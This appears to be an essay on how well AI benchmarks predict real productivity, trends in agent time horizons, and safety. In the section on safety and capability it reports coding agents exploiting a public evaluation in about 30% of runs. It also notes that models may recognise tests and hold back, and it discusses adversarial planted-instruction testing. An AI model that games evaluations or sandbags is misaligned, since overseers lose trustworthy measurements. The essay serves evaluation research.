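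Quality followed a different pattern from speed. On analytical and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.5 out of 7. When the models worked alone, their grades rose with the computing power used to train them, from below 4 for the weakest to about 6 for the strongest. When people worked with the models, the average grade was about 4.3 whichever model they used. People improved the weak models' drafts but made the strong models' drafts worse, even though any submission graded 5 or higher earned double pay. A benchmark of the models alone would have ranked their abilities correctly, but it would have been wrong to infer from it that people using stronger models would do better work.

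This result may not apply to all work. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Merali (2024) assigned each of 300 professional translators one of 13 models or no model. A tenfold increase in a model's training compute made translators 12.3% faster and also raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations.

Merali's results are also only indirect evidence about agents. For tasks that required several steps with outside tools, such as making a chart and emailing it, each year of model progress cut completion time by an estimated 4.8%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the participants used a text chatbot that couldn't operate the tools. The experiments relate productivity to release dates and computing power, not to benchmark scores, so they can't show whether one benchmark predicts productivity better than another, or whether a model that outscores its contemporaries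 on a benchmark saves its users more time.

### Messy tasks and the trend

A benchmark that is easier than real work can still be used to track AI progress, as long as it overstates agents' abilities by the same factor every year. If agents' real time horizon is always a tenth of their benchmark horizon, both double at the same rate. With a doubling time of 196 days, the real horizon would reach any given length about 21 months after the benchmark horizon, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings.

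METR checked part of this assumption in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of its paper on time horizons. It rated its tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources, an unfamiliar situation or a need to coordinate with others in real time. For tasks of the same length, each additional feature was associated with a success rate about 8% lower. But progress was not visibly slower on messier tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier and the tidier tasks.

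However, the tasks covered only the tidier end of the scale. They averaged 3.2 of the 16 features, and none had more than eight. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Progress could be just as fast on such work, but the data don't show that it is. In the current version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR warns that its trend may not carry over to real tasks, because they are rarely scored automatically and often involve other agents and require high reliability.

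The measured rate of progress can also depend on the benchmark. For models from 2024, METR's tasks gave a doubling time of 143 days, while SWE-bench Verified gave about 70 days. METR suspects that SWE-bench's time estimates are too short for its easiest tasks, which would make early models look worse than they were and progress look faster. An error that affected all tasks equally would not change the trend, but this one would because it is larger for easier tasks.

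A later revision was more reassuring. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although METR reused the old estimates for the earliest models. In a note on the limits of time horizons, also from January, METR (2026) says that different conventions for human completion times could change a horizon by a factor of more than 1.25, and that consistency matters most. Consistency helps in measuring a trend, but the horizons themselves could still be too long or too short.

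### Tests that should be unrepresentative

Some tests would fail at their purpose if they used a representative sample of tasks. For example, an evaluator testing whether an agent could break into a company's network wants an upper bound on its ability. Ordinary users rarely ask for this, and the agent may refuse when they do, so the evaluator switches off refusals, provides good tools and allows many attempts. Even if the agent succeeds in only 5% of attempts, an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

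Such a test shows what a determined person could do with the agent, not how often that will happen. A failed attempt can also be falsely reassuring, because the evaluator may have used poor tools or given up too early, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. The result is an upper bound on what an attacker could do only if the evaluator tried at least as hard as a real attacker would.

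Adversarial tests are also unrepresentative, in their case because an opponent picks the scenario. An agent that resists 95 of 100 kinds of planted instruction and always follows the other five would score 95% on an even mix, but an attacker who discovers one of the five can use it every time. If the developer fixes it, the attacker can look for another. The relevant quantity is therefore the minimum of m(a, s) over the scenarios an attacker can create, instead of the deployment average E[m(a, s)]. Past attacks are a poor guide to this minimum because attackers adapt to the agent.

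The minimum can be too strict a standard, though. If every agent is vulnerable to at least one attack, they all score zero, and a buyer can't use the test to choose between them. Measuring how much effort an attack takes is more useful, since an agent that fails after ten attempts is much riskier than one that fails after 10,000. A test also can't distinguish between models once they all pass, as with OpenAI's hard prompts on extremism.

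Diagnostic tests depart from deployment conditions to isolate a cause. Zhang and colleagues gave all their models equal preparation, which would not happen in a market, to find out how much unequal preparation affected the rankings. Laban and Hayashi's control presented a split instruction in a single bulleted message for a similar purpose, although few users write that way.

### Whether safety follows capability

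A capability benchmark does not necessarily rank agents by safety, because more capable agents can misbehave more often. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) found this pattern for one kind of misbehaviour, exploiting a public evaluation. Coding agents worked on 34 tasks over several rounds to raise a public score, while the researchers also measured their performance on private data. The agents exploited the public evaluation in 403 of 1,326 runs, or about 30%. The rank correlation between an agent's capability and how often it did this was 0.77 after five rounds and weaker in later rounds.

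Weak agents may have lacked the skill to exploit the evaluation, so the correlation doesn't prove that they were more honest. Either way, a user who chose among these 13 agents by capability would have tended to choose one that exploits evaluations more often.

Qi and colleagues also found uneven profiles in the 13 systems they measured. One system resisted every robustness attack but handled only 9% of the safety scenarios correctly. However, some safety measures do correlate, such as Sheahan and Carroll's ranking from everyday conversations and Petri's ranking from invented scenarios. Different kinds of misbehaviour may therefore share a common factor that is separate from capability. If so, an unrepresentative safety test could still rank models correctly for safety, but a capability benchmark would be a poor substitute for that test.

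### Decisions that need a ranking and decisions that need a level

| Decision | What the decision-maker needs to know |
|---|---|
| Choose between two agents at the same price | Which is better at the firm's work |
| Choose between a cheap agent and an expensive one | How large the difference in success is |
| Follow how fast agents improve | The trend on a consistent test |
| Decide how many people should check an agent's work | The failure rate |
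| Let an agent work without review | The failure rate and the harm per failure |
| Decide whether a model needs protection against misuse | The most that a skilled person could do with it |
| Let an agent read messages from strangers | How much effort a successful attack takes |

A ranking is enough only for the first decision. For the second, a benchmark can rank the agents correctly and still lead to the wrong choice. Suppose one agent costs $2 per task and another $1, and each failure costs $10 to repair. On a benchmark, the expensive agent succeeds 90% of the time and the cheap one 75%, so the expected costs are $3 and $3.50, and the expensive agent is the better buy. In deployment, the success rates are 70% and 65%. The expensive agent still succeeds more often, but the expected costs are now $5 and $4.50, so the cheap agent is the better buy. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case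 Attacks* (2026) makes the same point about its own measurements, noting that a stable ranking doesn't guarantee unchanged behaviour, because success rates depend on the difference between a model's ability and a task's difficulty.

Staffing and supervision depend on how often an agent fails. Suppose an agent does 1,000 coding tasks a month, and a firm plans for the 42% failure rate that SWE-bench tests showed in METR's study of maintainers. The firm would expect to redo 420 tasks. By the maintainers' standard, the failure rate was 24 percentage points higher, so the firm would have to redo about 660, even if every rival agent would do worse.
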